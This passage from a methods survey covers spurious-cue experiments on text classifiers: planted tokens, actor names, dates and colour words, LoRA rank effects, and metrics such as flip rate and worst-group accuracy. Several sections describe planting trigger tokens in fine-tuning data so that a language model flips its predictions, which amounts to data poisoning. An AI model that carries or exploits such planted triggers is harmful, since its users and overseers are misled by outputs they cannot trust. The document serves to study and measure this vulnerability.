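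Dranker and colleagues demonstrated the principle in an artificial task with strings of letters. They flipped 25% of the training labels and appended a letter that agreed with the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. A small network with standard training classified 85.3% of the training examples correctly, almost exactly the accuracy that the letter alone would give. It got 0% on the test examples, where the letter always indicated the wrong answer.

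They then gave BERT a similar cue, without added noise, on SNLI, a large collection of human-written sentence pairs for natural language inference. Every example had a token that agreed with the label 80% of the time on average. When the token was always wrong in the test data, BERT still scored 79.2%, about ten points below a model trained without the cue. Dranker and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the competing evidence, since a model could reach about 90% from the sentences alone. BERT did make some use of the token, scoring 93.5% on test data with the same 80% agreement as in training, compared with 90.0% for the model without the cue. The token probably helped most with sentence pairs that were hard to judge.

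Some theoretical work supports this pattern. *Freeze then Train* (2022) finds that, in a simple two-layer linear network, standard training is guaranteed to learn useful features from the content only if the content is less noisy than the spurious feature. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024), which studies linear classifiers, notes that label noise can also represent tasks where the content never fully determines the label. Adding label noise to an easy dataset like AG News may therefore mimic a harder one, although random flips do not concentrate in ambiguous texts as real hard cases do.

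*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* measured the effect of noise on AG News. Its classifier was a linear layer trained on top of a frozen, pretrained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The cue was again a colour word for each topic, and in the test it always pointed to a wrong topic.

| Share of training labels with noise | Test accuracy after standard training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80.7% |
| 10% | 64.5% |
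| 20% | 41.0% |
| 25% | 30.9% |

Noise could also have lowered accuracy by making the topics harder to learn. That is unlikely to be the main reason, because invariant risk minimisation reached 73% to 81% on the same noisy data. Training a model on the noisy labels without any cue would check this more directly. Anyone who adds noise should also run the test without noise, since the same colour words look like a modest problem in the first row and a severe one in the last.

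### How reliance grows with strength

He et al. varied the cheating rate on SNLI and tested each model with a random cue. BERT and two older models coped well with low rates, but their accuracy fell clearly once the rate passed 0.6, a rate at which the cue agrees with the label in 73% of examples. At 0.9, accuracy was about 20% lower than without a cue. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) reports a similar experiment on MNLI, a sentence-pair dataset with more varied sources, in which an ordinary classifier also became biased quickly as the cue grew stronger.

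*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a similar result outside text classification. It trained language-model agents with reinforcement learning and correlated a cue in the prompt with the use of a search tool. The agents followed the cue on mathematics problems when the correlation was 80% or more, but hardly at all when it was 70% or less. The paper does not establish whether the threshold holds for other cues or larger training runs.

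We can't assume that 70% is a safe level, because the cue in these experiments appeared in most or all of the examples and competed with content of a particular quality. The label-noise results suggest that models would start to rely on the same cue at a lower strength if the content predicted the label less reliably. The cue's effect also depends on how often it appears, and the best evidence on this comes from film reviews.

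### Actor names in film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) built the ActorCorr dataset from IMDB reviews. A program found actors' names in each review, estimated each actor's gender from the first name, and made the review a template where the name could be swapped for that of another actor of the same gender. They cut each review to two sentences, around an actor's name where possible. The training set has 24,862 reviews, half positive and half negative. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* later used ActorCorr for the Freeman and Sandler experiment described earlier.

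In each training run, one "Good" actor appeared in a small number of positive reviews and one "Bad" actor in a small number of negative ones. Each run used one of four pairs: Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler, Meryl Streep and Kristen Stewart, Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage, or Cate Blanchett and Megan Fox. Eshuijs and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that predicts the next token of a text, with a prompt that listed "A" for negative and "B" for positive. They took whichever letter scored higher as the model's answer.

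The test set contains about 10,000 reviews, each in three versions: with the original actor, with the Good actor and with the Bad actor. The main measure, Anti-Correlated Accuracy Change (ACAC), is the drop in accuracy when the misleading actor replaces the original one, averaged over the two classes. With each actor in 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84.1% to 54.3% when the Bad actor appeared, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 69.9% to 33.4% when the Good actor did. The ACAC was 33 points. (One sentence in the paper gives this frequency as 0.03%, but it also gives the count as 72 reviews, which is 0.3% of the training set.)

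The appendix lists accuracies for each pair at five frequencies. The table below averages them over the four pairs, for negative reviews only.

| Frequency in training | Reviews per actor | Original actor | Good actor | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 2 | 75.5% | 74.8% | 0.7 |
| 0.03% | about 7 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 24 | 78.3% | 70.4% | 7.9 |
| 0.3% | 72 | 69.9% | 33.4% | 36.5 |
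| 1% | about 250 | 76.8% | 3.6% | 73.3 |

At a frequency of 0.03%, the names had almost no effect. At 0.1% they did some damage, and at 1% a favourable name made GPT-2 misjudge nearly every negative review. An ordinary test would have missed this because accuracy on reviews with their original actors, averaged over both classes, stayed between 77% and 78% at every frequency.

The average at 0.1% combines two pairs for which accuracy fell by about 15 points and two for which it fell by less than one point. Each pair was run only once at each frequency, so the difference could come from the names or from chance in training. An experimenter who had tried only Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage might have concluded that 24 reviews containing the cue are harmless.

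These results also show the limits of the information measures above. When each actor appears in 0.3% of the reviews, always with the same label, a rule based only on the names scores 50.3%, and the names carry about 0.006 bits. Both measures average over the whole training set, where nearly every review lacks a name, but the test puts a name into every review. In the few training reviews that had one, the name predicted the label every time, whereas GPT-2 reached only about 77% accuracy from the text. Cue-only accuracy therefore indicates how much a model can gain overall by using a cue, but it is a poor guide to how the model will treat a review that contains the cue.

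Eshuijs and colleagues also varied purity, their term for strength, while keeping the frequency at 0.1%. At 80% purity, about one in five reviews naming a given actor had the opposite label, and the misleading names still lowered accuracy by 4 points. This effect was much smaller than that of a consistent name at 1% frequency.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* used much higher frequencies with its frozen DistilBERT. Purity was 100% in one half of the training data and 85% in the other.

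| Reviews with an inserted actor | ACAC after standard training |
|---|---|
| 5% | 18.6 points |
| 10% | 16.0 points |
| 25% | 29.1 points |

The paper treats the rise from 10% to 25% as confirmation that a more common cue is more attractive, but the figure for 5% is higher than the one for 10%, so the trend is irregular. GPT-2 lost more accuracy with each name in 0.3% of the reviews than DistilBERT did at 25%. This may be partly because fine-tuning can change how a model represents a name, whereas a linear layer has to use the representation it gets. The lower purity probably contributed too. No single dose-response curve will hold for all models, so a frequency that was harmless in one experiment may be harmful in another.

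### A minimum grid

Prevalence and strength have separate effects, so a test should vary both. For one cue on SST-2, a reasonable minimum is three prevalences and three strengths. The table is based on the 6,920 full sentences, with the classes treated as balanced. "Exceptions" are negative sentences that carry the positive cue.

| Prevalence | Strength | Positive sentences to mark | Negative sentences to mark | Exceptions | Cue-only accuracy |
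|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 21 | 50.4% |
| 1% | 90% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 7 | 50.8% |
| 1% | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0 | 51% |
| 10% | 70% | 14% | 6% | 208 | 54% |
| 10% | 90% | 18% | 2% | 69 | 58% |
| 10% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0 | 60% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1,038 | 70% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 346 | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 100% |

The lowest prevalence gives 69 marked sentences, close to the 72 reviews per actor that had a large effect on GPT-2. The strengths of 70% and 90% lie on either side of the apparent threshold in the sentence-pair and tool-use experiments. The 100% rows are for comparison, because even a few exceptions may change what a model learns.

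The grid also includes four controls. One model is trained without any cue. The other three, one for each prevalence, are trained with the cue at a strength of 50%, so it does not predict the label. If a control's predictions change with the cue, the cause is pretraining or the disturbance to the text, not the injected correlation.

On AG News, a cue for a single topic cannot reach a prevalence of 50%. The closest equivalent is one cue per topic, each on 12.5% of the articles, which leaves half of the articles unmarked. At a strength of 90%, the cue-only rule then scores 57.5%. The control strength is 25% instead of 50%, because a cue that points to one of four topics matches the label 25% of the time by chance.

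Each setting needs several runs with different random seeds. Low-prevalence settings also need runs with different cues, because the actor pairs differed so much at 0.1%. Five runs of each of the 13 settings makes 65 training runs, which is feasible on a dataset as small as SST-2. If that is too many, dropping the 70% rows is better than relying on single runs.

For each setting, the most useful figures to report are the numbers of texts with and without the cue under each label, counted after tokenization and truncation. Readers can calculate prevalence, strength and cue-only accuracy from those counts, whatever the paper calls them. Percentages alone are not enough, because 1% prevalence means 69 examples on SST-2 and 1,200 on AG News. The paper should also state which mechanism generated the correlation, how the program chose a cue when it did not match the label, how much label noise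 there was, and whether the noise was added before or after the cue.

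## Building the test sets and measuring reliance on the cue

Measuring a model's reliance on a cue requires several versions of each test text that differ only in the cue. The example in this section uses SST-2 with two cues, a final "!" associated with the "positive" label in training and a final ";" associated with "negative". Because each label has its own cue, every test sentence has one version in which the cue matches the true label and one in which it doesn't.

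### Versions of the same test texts

The insertion procedure saved an unmarked base version of every text. The test sets start from those base texts:

```
for each test sentence:
    clean       = base
    aligned     = base + the cue for its own label
    conflicting = base + the cue for the other label
```

For the negative sentence "the movie is well done , but slow", the aligned version ends in ";" and the conflicting version in "!". An AG News article has three conflicting versions, one for each wrong topic. Running all three and averaging the results is better than picking one, because a Business cue may change the model's prediction on a technology story when a Sports cue would not.

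Adding the same cue to every test text, whatever its label, is also useful. This test needs no labels because the experimenter only counts how often the model predicts each class, so it works even on the 1,821 SST-2 test sentences whose labels GLUE withholds. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, to fine-tune a model on data in which a date appeared only in texts of class 0. They then added a date to all 25,000 test texts. The model assigned 24,686 of them to class 0, compared with 14,003 for a model fine-tuned without the dates.

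An experiment with a single cue, like the grid in the previous section, has only two versions of each sentence, with and without the cue. Negative sentences with a "!" are conflicting cases, but positive sentences have no conflicting version unless the absence of the mark counts as one. The drop in accuracy on negative sentences should then be reported separately, because averaging it with a drop of zero on positive sentences would halve it.

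Two quick checks can prevent false results. The first is to run the finished model twice on the clean set, which should give the same answers. If it doesn't, dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, may still be on. The second is to compare the tokenized versions of each sentence, which should differ only in the cue.

### The control run

The control models in the previous section's grid show how much pretraining or the edit itself changes predictions. With two cues, the experimenter trains the control on the same texts, with the same number of each mark but placed at random.

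Suppose the main model scores 95.5% on the aligned set and 71% on the conflicting set, while the control scores 90.5% and 88.5%. The gaps are 24.5 and 2 points, so about 22.5 points of the main model's gap come from the correlation in its training data. This figure is approximate because an association from pretraining may also make the injected correlation easier to learn. Retraining with the two marks swapped between the labels would test for that.

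A model trained without any marks is a weaker control. It could not have learned that the marks are irrelevant, so they may disrupt its predictions more.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues ran a similar check for *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, the study that planted nonsense tokens. They used test sets where every text had a cue that determined its label. Models trained with the cue scored at least 99.7%, so they clearly used it, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. But the labels had nothing to do with the rest of the text, so a model would score about 50% whether it ignored the cue or the strange tokens confused it. The check therefore can't show how much the tokens disturb a model that never learned the rule.

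Replacing the cue with a neutral substitute at test time is an easier control. For part of their analysis, Eshuijs and colleagues replaced the actor's name with a random one of the same gender and length. One of their models classified 83.1% of positive reviews correctly with a random name and 63.5% with the Bad actor, so the drop depended on which name the review contained. For a punctuation cue, the neutral substitute would be a mark that appeared equally often with both labels in training.

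### Five measures from one table

The table below contains invented results for 1,000 test sentences, half positive and half negative. Each row groups sentences that the model scored alike. The scores are log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the model's probability for "positive". A score of zero means p is 50%, and the model predicts "positive" whenever the score is above zero.

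| Log-odds, no cue | Log-odds, "!" | Log-odds, ";" | Positive sentences | Negative sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 400 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 50 | 35 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 30 | 150 |
| −3.0 | −2.0 | −4.0 | 10 | 290 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 10 |

In the first four rows, "!" raises the score by 1 and ";" lowers it by 1. The last row contains 20 borderline sentences whose scores move slightly the wrong way, as a few usually do. Counting the correct answers gives the accuracy for each label and cue. For example, the model gets negative sentences with "!" right only in the last two rows, so it gets 300 out of 500 right.

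| | No cue | "!" | ";" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentences | 92% | 96% | 82% |
| Negative sentences | 88% | 60% | 95% |

Overall accuracy is therefore 90% on the clean set, 95.5% on the aligned set and 71% on the conflicting set. These results give all five measures:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned minus conflicting accuracy | accuracy(aligned) − accuracy(conflicting) | 95.5 − 71 = 24.5 points |
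| Clean minus conflicting accuracy (ACAC) | average over labels of accuracy(clean) − accuracy(conflicting) | (10 + 28) / 2 = 19 points |
| Worst-group accuracy | lowest accuracy for any combination of label and cue | 60% |
| Flip rate | share of texts with different predictions in the aligned and conflicting versions | 285 / 1,000 = 28.5% |
| Log-odds shift | average of log-odds with "!" − log-odds with ";" | 1.95 |

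### Aligned minus conflicting accuracy

This measure combines how much right cues help a model with how much wrong ones hurt it. In the example, the model gains 5.5 points from right cues and loses 19 from wrong ones. Both versions have a mark at the end, so the measure largely cancels out the effect of adding a mark.

The measured drop in performance depends on how completely the test set reverses the cue. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* reports that BERT scored 63.4% on Yelp reviews when the word "honestly" was distributed across star ratings as in training, and 36.4% when the distribution was reversed. But three-star reviews had a 50% chance of containing the word in both test sets, and the chance for two- and four-star reviews moved only between 25% and 75%. A complete reversal would probably have produced a gap larger than 27 points.

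A test set with only aligned cues cannot show harm, because using the cue makes the model more accurate. Mateos Salles and colleagues compared a clean set with a set like this, so they measured reliance as a rise in accuracy. That rise is also limited, since a model that is 90% accurate without the cue can gain at most 10 points from it, even if a wrong cue would bring its accuracy down to zero.

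### Clean minus conflicting accuracy

ACAC, which Eshuijs and colleagues introduced for their actor names, measures only the harm. It is the most natural choice for measuring how much worse a model does when a misleading cue appears in an ordinary text, but it needs a sensible clean set. If every training text had a cue, texts without one differ from the training data, and low accuracy on them will make the harm look small.

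The average over classes can hide large differences between them. The 19-point drop in the example is the average of a 10-point drop on positive sentences and a 28-point drop on negative ones. If accuracy rises on one class and falls on the other, the changes can even cancel out. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on each class without a cue and predicts "positive" more often when a text ends in either mark. On the conflicting set, its accuracy might rise to 95% on positive sentences and fall to 65% on negative ones. Its ACAC would be zero, although the marks changed many of its answers. In one actor-name test in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, gaps of 14.8 and −5.1 points partly cancelled, giving an average of 4.9. Reporting the gap for each class avoids the problem.

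Pooling the test sets also hides reliance. The example model averages 85.5% accuracy over the clean, aligned and conflicting sets, the same as a model that ignored both marks and scored 85.5% on each set. The average hides the difference because gains on aligned sentences offset some of the losses on conflicting ones. Adding a "!" to every text hides reliance in the same way. The example model then scores 78%, the average of 96% on positive sentences and 60% on negative ones.

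### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is the easiest measure to interpret if the goal is to guarantee a minimum level of performance. It does not fully measure reliance on the cue, because a group can be hard for other reasons. A model that scores 60% on every group has the same worst-group accuracy as the example model but does not rely on the cue at all. Comparing worst-group accuracy with the clean accuracy for the same label, 88% in the example, helps separate the effect of the cue from the difficulty of the group.

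The lowest of several noisy accuracy estimates also tends to be too low, and more so as the number of groups grows. Even if a model were equally accurate on every group, one would score below the rest by chance. Two labels and three cue conditions give six groups, but AG News with four topic cues and a clean condition has twenty. The groups should be the same size where possible, which is easy here because every sentence appears in every version.

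### Flip rate

The flip rate counts changed answers whether or not they were right, so it also works on unlabelled text. In the example, 285 sentences get different answers with "!" and ";". Of these, 265 move in the direction of the cue and 20 move against it. The accuracy gap of 24.5 points reflects only the difference, 245, so it understates how many answers changed. The flip rate, in contrast, counts the 20 borderline sentences as reliance even though they moved against the cue. The control run's flip rate shows how many such changes to expect.

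Papers define the flip rate differently. *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026) uses "manipulation success rate" in one place for predictions that the token moves away from the true label, and in another for any predictions that differ between the clean and conflicting versions. In the example, the conflicting cue turns 200 right answers into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into right ones, so the rate would be 20% under the first definition and 21% under the second. Comparing the aligned and conflicting versions gives 28.5% for the same model.

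Mateos Salles reports rates of 83.2% and 85.2% on SST-2 by the broader definition, which are probably close to the maximum. If a model already labels a negative sentence "positive", a positive cue can't flip the prediction, so even a model that relied completely on the cue would have a flip rate near its clean accuracy. Mateos Salles also measured the share of predictions that moved towards the intended class. This is especially useful on AG News, where a Sports cue might move a Business story into World, which wouldn't be evidence that the model had learned what the cue stood for.

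### Log-odds shift

The log-odds shift can detect reliance on the cue even when no answers change. In the example, 715 sentences get the same answer with either mark because they are far from the boundary, yet the cue moves the log-odds of each by 2. A dataset with fewer borderline texts would therefore have a lower flip rate even if the model relied on the cue just as much.

The same shift in log-odds also changes the probability by different amounts depending on the starting point. Going from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers the probability of "positive" from 62% to 38%, whereas going from 3 to 2 only lowers it from 95% to 88%. For a model like the GPT-2 classifier of Eshuijs and colleagues, which chooses between the letters "A" and "B", the log-odds are the difference between the two letters' scores.

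This measure's weakness is that its scale depends on how confident the model is. Longer training often makes a model's log-odds more extreme. A shift of 2 would change many answers if the clean log-odds typically had an absolute value of 1, but few if it were 8. Comparisons between models should therefore include the average absolute value of the clean log-odds.

### Sampling error

A test set is only a sample of the sentences that the experimenter could have used. The usual standard error of an accuracy p on n sentences is:

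```
standard error = square root of (p × (1 − p) / n)
```

For the 872 validation sentences of SST-2, the standard error is 1.0 point at 90% accuracy and 1.7 points at 60%. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so if the measured conflicting accuracy is 60%, the true value could plausibly be anything from 57% to 63%. Accuracy on one class is measured on only about half of the sentences, which raises the standard error at 60% to 2.3 points. For the 7,600 test items of AG News, the standard error at 90% is only 0.3 points.

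The error of a difference between two versions is smaller than these figures suggest, because both contain the same sentences. If a share b of the predictions goes from right to wrong and a share c goes from wrong to right:

```
standard error of the drop = square root of ((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)
```

With the example's 20% and 1% and a test set of 872 sentences, the standard error is 1.4 points. Treating the two test sets as unrelated would give 1.8 points.

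McNemar's test uses the same two counts. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) describes it as the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same items. It works equally well for comparing one classifier on two versions of the test set. The statistic is the squared difference between the counts divided by their sum, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the example, the statistic is (200 − 10)² / 210 = 172. If a control model lost 12 answers and gained 5, it would be 49 / 17 = 2.9, which is compatible with no effect.

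A non-significant result doesn't prove that a model ignores the cue. Card and colleagues estimated that even the full SST-2 test set of 1,821 sentences could reliably detect only differences of about 1 point or more between the best models of 2020. With 872 sentences, the smallest detectable difference would be closer to 1.5 points.

### Several training seeds

The standard error accounts for the choice of test sentences but not for random variation between training runs. A random seed sets the starting weights of the classification layer and the order of the training examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, changing only these two things. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary validation data.

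They then tested the models on sentence pairs in which word overlap, a natural cue, pointed to the wrong answer. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although both use the same words. The models' accuracy on pairs of this kind ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A researcher who had trained only one model could have concluded either that BERT always follows the cue or that it usually does not, and ordinary accuracy would not have revealed this variation.

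Differences in pretraining also make results vary. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared models that started from separately pretrained copies of BERT. On the misleading examples from the same test, two models agreed on 88% of answers if they shared a pretrained copy and on 82% if they did not. A result from one downloaded copy of BERT may therefore be partly specific to that copy.

Suppose five runs have accuracies of 55%, 62%, 71%, 74% and 78% on the conflicting test set. The mean is 68% and the standard deviation is 9.4 points, so the standard error of the mean is 9.4 / √5 = 4.2 points. That is more than twice the sampling error from 872 sentences. Pooling the runs into 4,360 predictions would make the result look far more precise than it is, because there are only five runs and they all use the same sentences.

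Some set-ups need fewer runs. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* trained only a linear layer on a frozen model, and the ACAC of standard training on its actor-name test had a standard deviation of just 0.2 points over three seeds. Results from full fine-tuning are less predictable. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found large differences between five seeds on several language tasks, and no evidence that any seed, including the popular 42, was generally better than the others.

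The report should include all runs. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) showed that the best of many runs can score substantially higher than a typical one, so comparing one method's best run with another's average run will show a difference that isn't there.

### Choosing settings without the conflicting set

The learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the strength of any remedy can all affect how much a model relies on the cue. Experimenters should not choose these settings by their accuracy on the conflicting set, because someone with a real dataset usually doesn't know which cue will mislead the model and so has no such set to tune on. Picking the setting with the highest score also overstates accuracy, because part of that score is luck. If ten settings all had a true accuracy of 60% and independent errors, the best of them on 872 sentences would score about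 2.5 points too high on average.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* chose the penalty weight for invariant risk minimisation from four values according to accuracy on test data with the cue reversed. On AG News with colour words and no label noise, the four values gave accuracies from 67.7% to 80.9%, compared with 80.7% for standard training, so the choice of weight determined which method scored higher. The paper used one weight, 100, for all its main experiments, which limits the advantage gained by choosing it on test data. In this setting, that weight did worse than standard training.

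The safer method is to hold out part of the training data, with the cue at its training strength, and choose settings by accuracy on that part. This will tend to favour models that use the cue, but so would ordinary tuning on a dataset with an unnoticed cue. On SST-2, the held-out sentences have to come from the training file because the 872 validation sentences are the test set. If a remedy needs conflicting examples for tuning, they should come from different texts than the test examples, and the report should give their number.

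### Reporting checklist

A report of an injected-cue test should include:

- one example of each test version, as the model receives it after tokenization
- the number of test texts, and the rule for choosing the wrong cue if there are more than two labels
- clean, aligned and conflicting accuracy for each label separately
- the same accuracies for the control model with randomly placed marks
- the flip rate, with the two versions it compares and the number of flips towards and against the cue
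- the log-odds shift, with the average size of the clean log-odds
- the standard error of each drop in accuracy, calculated from paired predictions
- the number of training seeds and the result of every run
- the data used to choose each setting, and whether any of it had conflicting cues

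## How the choice of model and training method changes reliance

The same injected cue can affect one model much more than another, and its effect also depends on the training method. Experimenters use four main methods to turn a language model into a classifier. Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them. A linear probe leaves the model unchanged and trains only a weighted sum of its activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. In-context learning puts the labelled examples in the prompt instead of training on them.

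LoRA's rank setting limits how complex the correction can be. Changing every entry of a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix independently means learning a million numbers. LoRA instead builds the change by multiplying two thin matrices, which together hold 2,000 numbers at rank 1 and 128,000 at rank 64. A rank-1 correction can shift a layer's output along only one direction, which may be enough to learn a rule about a single mark but not to capture sentiment fully.

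### One date per review

Mateos Salles and colleagues tested how models fine-tuned with LoRA respond to injected cues. They used IMDB reviews, financial news with three labels, five-option common-sense questions and short biographies labelled with one of 28 occupations. Their main models had between 22 million and 8 billion parameters, and they trained each at LoRA ranks 1, 16, 32 and 64. The cue was a date, a country name or an HTML tag, and they added it only to texts of a single class.

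In the experiment described earlier, adding a date to every test review made a rank-64 model assign nearly all 25,000 reviews to class 0. When the researchers instead paired dates with class 1 in training, the model assigned 24,488 to class 1. Since the test set is balanced, accuracy must have been close to 50% in both cases. The dates varied from review to review, so the model had learned to respond to dates in general, not to one string.

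The date correlated perfectly with the class in training, appearing in every review of one class and none of the other, so a model could fit all the labels from the date alone. The result shows that a single token is enough for a model to learn a shortcut, but not that the token would dominate if the cue were rarer or sometimes wrong.

### LoRA rank under light and heavy injection

The more surprising result concerns rank. The researchers marked half of the training texts in one class. Light injection added a single token to each marked text, while heavy injection added enough tokens to equal 10% of the text's length, such as 20 dates in a 200-token review.

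The measure of reliance is accuracy on a cued test set minus accuracy on a clean one. Under light injection, this gap grew with rank for the smallest model on IMDB. Under heavy injection, it mostly shrank at higher ranks, as the table shows for IMDB.

| Model | Parameters | Gap at rank 1 | Gap at rank 16 | Gap at rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Arctic-embed-xs | 22 million | 20.1 points | 8.3 | 7.0 |
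| OpenELM-270M | 270 million | 18.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Snowflake Arctic-embed-l | 335 million | 11.6 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| OpenELM-3B | 3 billion | 8.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that a higher rank makes a model more vulnerable to light injection but more robust to heavy injection. However, their cued test set contains only aligned cues and no reversed ones, which limits how large the gap can be.

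If half of one class is marked, only a quarter of the IMDB test reviews have a cue, so the gap can be at most 25 points. The smallest model at rank 1 had a gap of 20.1 points, which means the dates raised its accuracy on the marked reviews by about 80 points. Without them, it must have classified at most about 20% of those reviews correctly. It had apparently learned to treat a missing date as evidence for the other class.

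At the other end of the table, Llama-3-8B gained about 3.4 points on the marked reviews at rank 64. It may have ignored the dates, or it may have followed them completely but gained little because it was already 96% accurate on those reviews. The gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but adding dates to reviews of the other class would.

The limit also makes it hard to compare datasets. With five balanced answer options, half of one class is a tenth of the test set, so the maximum gap is about 10 points. Several models reached 10.0 points on the common-sense questions, the most the test could detect. With 28 occupations, the maximum is about 1.8 points, so a gap of 0.9 points is relatively large.

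### Token type, position and length of training

This table gives the light injection results from Mateos Salles's thesis by token type, as gaps in percentage points for Arctic-embed-l on IMDB.

| Token type | Light, rank 1 | Light, rank 64 | Heavy, rank 1 | Heavy, rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 4.2 | 3.6 | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| Country name | 0.7 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| HTML tag | 0.7 | 2.8 | 9.9 | 4.3 |

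The pattern for light injection held for country names and HTML tags but not for dates, where the gap shrank slightly as rank increased. The cue's position made hardly any difference. Under heavy injection at rank 1, the gap was 11.6 points with dates at the start, 11.5 at the end and 11.7 at random positions.

At rank 64, all six conditions in the table have gaps of 2.8 to 4.3 points. Full fine-tuning of the same model gave 4.3. The gaps may be similar because they are all close to the limit. A gap of 4 points is a gain of 16 points on the marked reviews, which would take a model from 84% accuracy to 100%. If so, higher rank under heavy injection improved the model's classification of clean reviews without making it less likely to follow a date.

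Results at different training lengths fit this pattern. After 500 training steps under heavy injection, the smallest model had a gap of 20.1 points at rank 1 and 7.0 at rank 64. After 30,000 steps, the gaps were 5.3 and 4.3 points. Longer training did not remove the effect, as the paper emphasises, but it reduced the difference between ranks from about 13 points to 1. Much of the apparent benefit of a higher rank may therefore come from learning the task faster.

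Mateos Salles offers a different explanation, in which the cue, which needs only one direction, competes for LoRA's limited capacity with the content, which needs several. Extra rank strengthens the shortcut when the cue alone is enough to fit the training data, and otherwise goes to the content. The thesis presents this as plausible, not proven. The explanation doesn't fit the two conditions well, because they differ only in the number of copies in each marked review. Both mark half of one class, and a cue-only rule would get 75% of the training reviews right in either case.

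### Larger models and full fine-tuning

The gap generally shrinks with model size in the first table, but the larger 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small broke the pattern. After heavy injection with dates, it had a gap of 12.3 points on IMDB, which is a gain of about 49 points on the marked reviews. A single result from one setting can't establish that very large models are worse, but it does show that size alone doesn't protect a model.

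The effect also appears with training methods other than LoRA. DoRA, a LoRA variant that handles the size and direction of the weight change separately, gave a similar pattern on IMDB under heavy injection, with the smallest model's gap falling from 14.3 points at rank 1 to 6.2 at rank 64. Full fine-tuning produced gaps of 1.5 points for OpenELM-270M, 6.2 for Llama-3.2-3B and 14.8 for OpenELM-3B. The gaps for the two 3-billion-parameter models are much larger than LoRA's at rank 64 under heavy injection.

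Updating fewer weights can reduce reliance on spurious cues. *Belief-Sim* (2026), which used language models to simulate how different groups respond to misinformation, compared full fine-tuning with training only the final layer. On one dataset, removing a shortcut feature changed 11.0% of a Qwen model's predictions after full fine-tuning and none after training only the final layer. But a classifier trained on a frozen model can still rely heavily on a cue that the model's activations represent clearly, as the linear layer on a frozen DistilBERT did with colour words in the earlier label-noise experiment.

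### Predicting which feature a model will learn

Most injected-cue tests use one cue and one task, so they reveal little about how cues compare. A feature-strength study from August 2026 compared 37 text features in pairs, including language, formality, the presence of code and several kinds of planted string. It could build suitable passages for 663 of the 666 possible pairs.

The training data contained only two of the four possible combinations of two binary features. For language and code, one class was Spanish code and the other English prose, so either feature predicted the label perfectly. The test used the other two combinations, Spanish prose and English code, for which the two features predicted different labels. The study ran each pair of features in both orientations, for a total of 1,326 contests, mainly on Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

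The outcome of each contest was the average log-odds in favour of one feature over the two conflicting cells. The study then gave every feature a single strength score, chosen so that differences between scores matched the outcomes as closely as possible:

```
average log-odds for A over B ≈ strength(A) − strength(B)
```

This works like Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. If language had a strength of 9 and code a strength of 4 (invented numbers), the expected log-odds would be 5, and a typical model would give the language-based answer a probability of about 99%.

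To test the scores, the study left out one pair at a time and predicted its result from all the others. The fit was 0.74 for full fine-tuning and 0.85 for linear probes, where 1 is perfect. The predicted winner was correct in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. This suggests that, at least with two classes, an experimenter could test a new cue against a few other features and then estimate how it will do against a task. The pattern held only partly in a version with six features at once, so the scores may not apply to AG News with a cue for each topic.

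AI tools wrote much of the study's code and ran most of its experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The study's author thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but put the chance that the overall story was right at around 80%. The author worried most about the passages, which one language model wrote and another checked, because a flaw in them could affect many of the 663 pairs at once.

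### Inserted strings and why probes disagree with fine-tuning

The strongest features included Spanish versus English and "leetspeak", a spelling style that replaces letters with digits ("l33t"). Both affect nearly every word. Lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect lies could easily learn a different feature that happens to distinguish the examples.

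Several features were exact strings of the kind used in injected-cue tests, including the ordinary word "walnut", the invented word "vornetic", a random string of characters, a specific emoji and the closing sentence "This concludes the passage." Fine-tuning gave many of these strings much more weight than their effect on the model's average activations would suggest. The strength scores from the two methods had a rank correlation of only 0.63 over all 37 features, compared with 0.87 in an earlier version with 21 features. The planted strings and safety-related features added later caused most of the disagreement.

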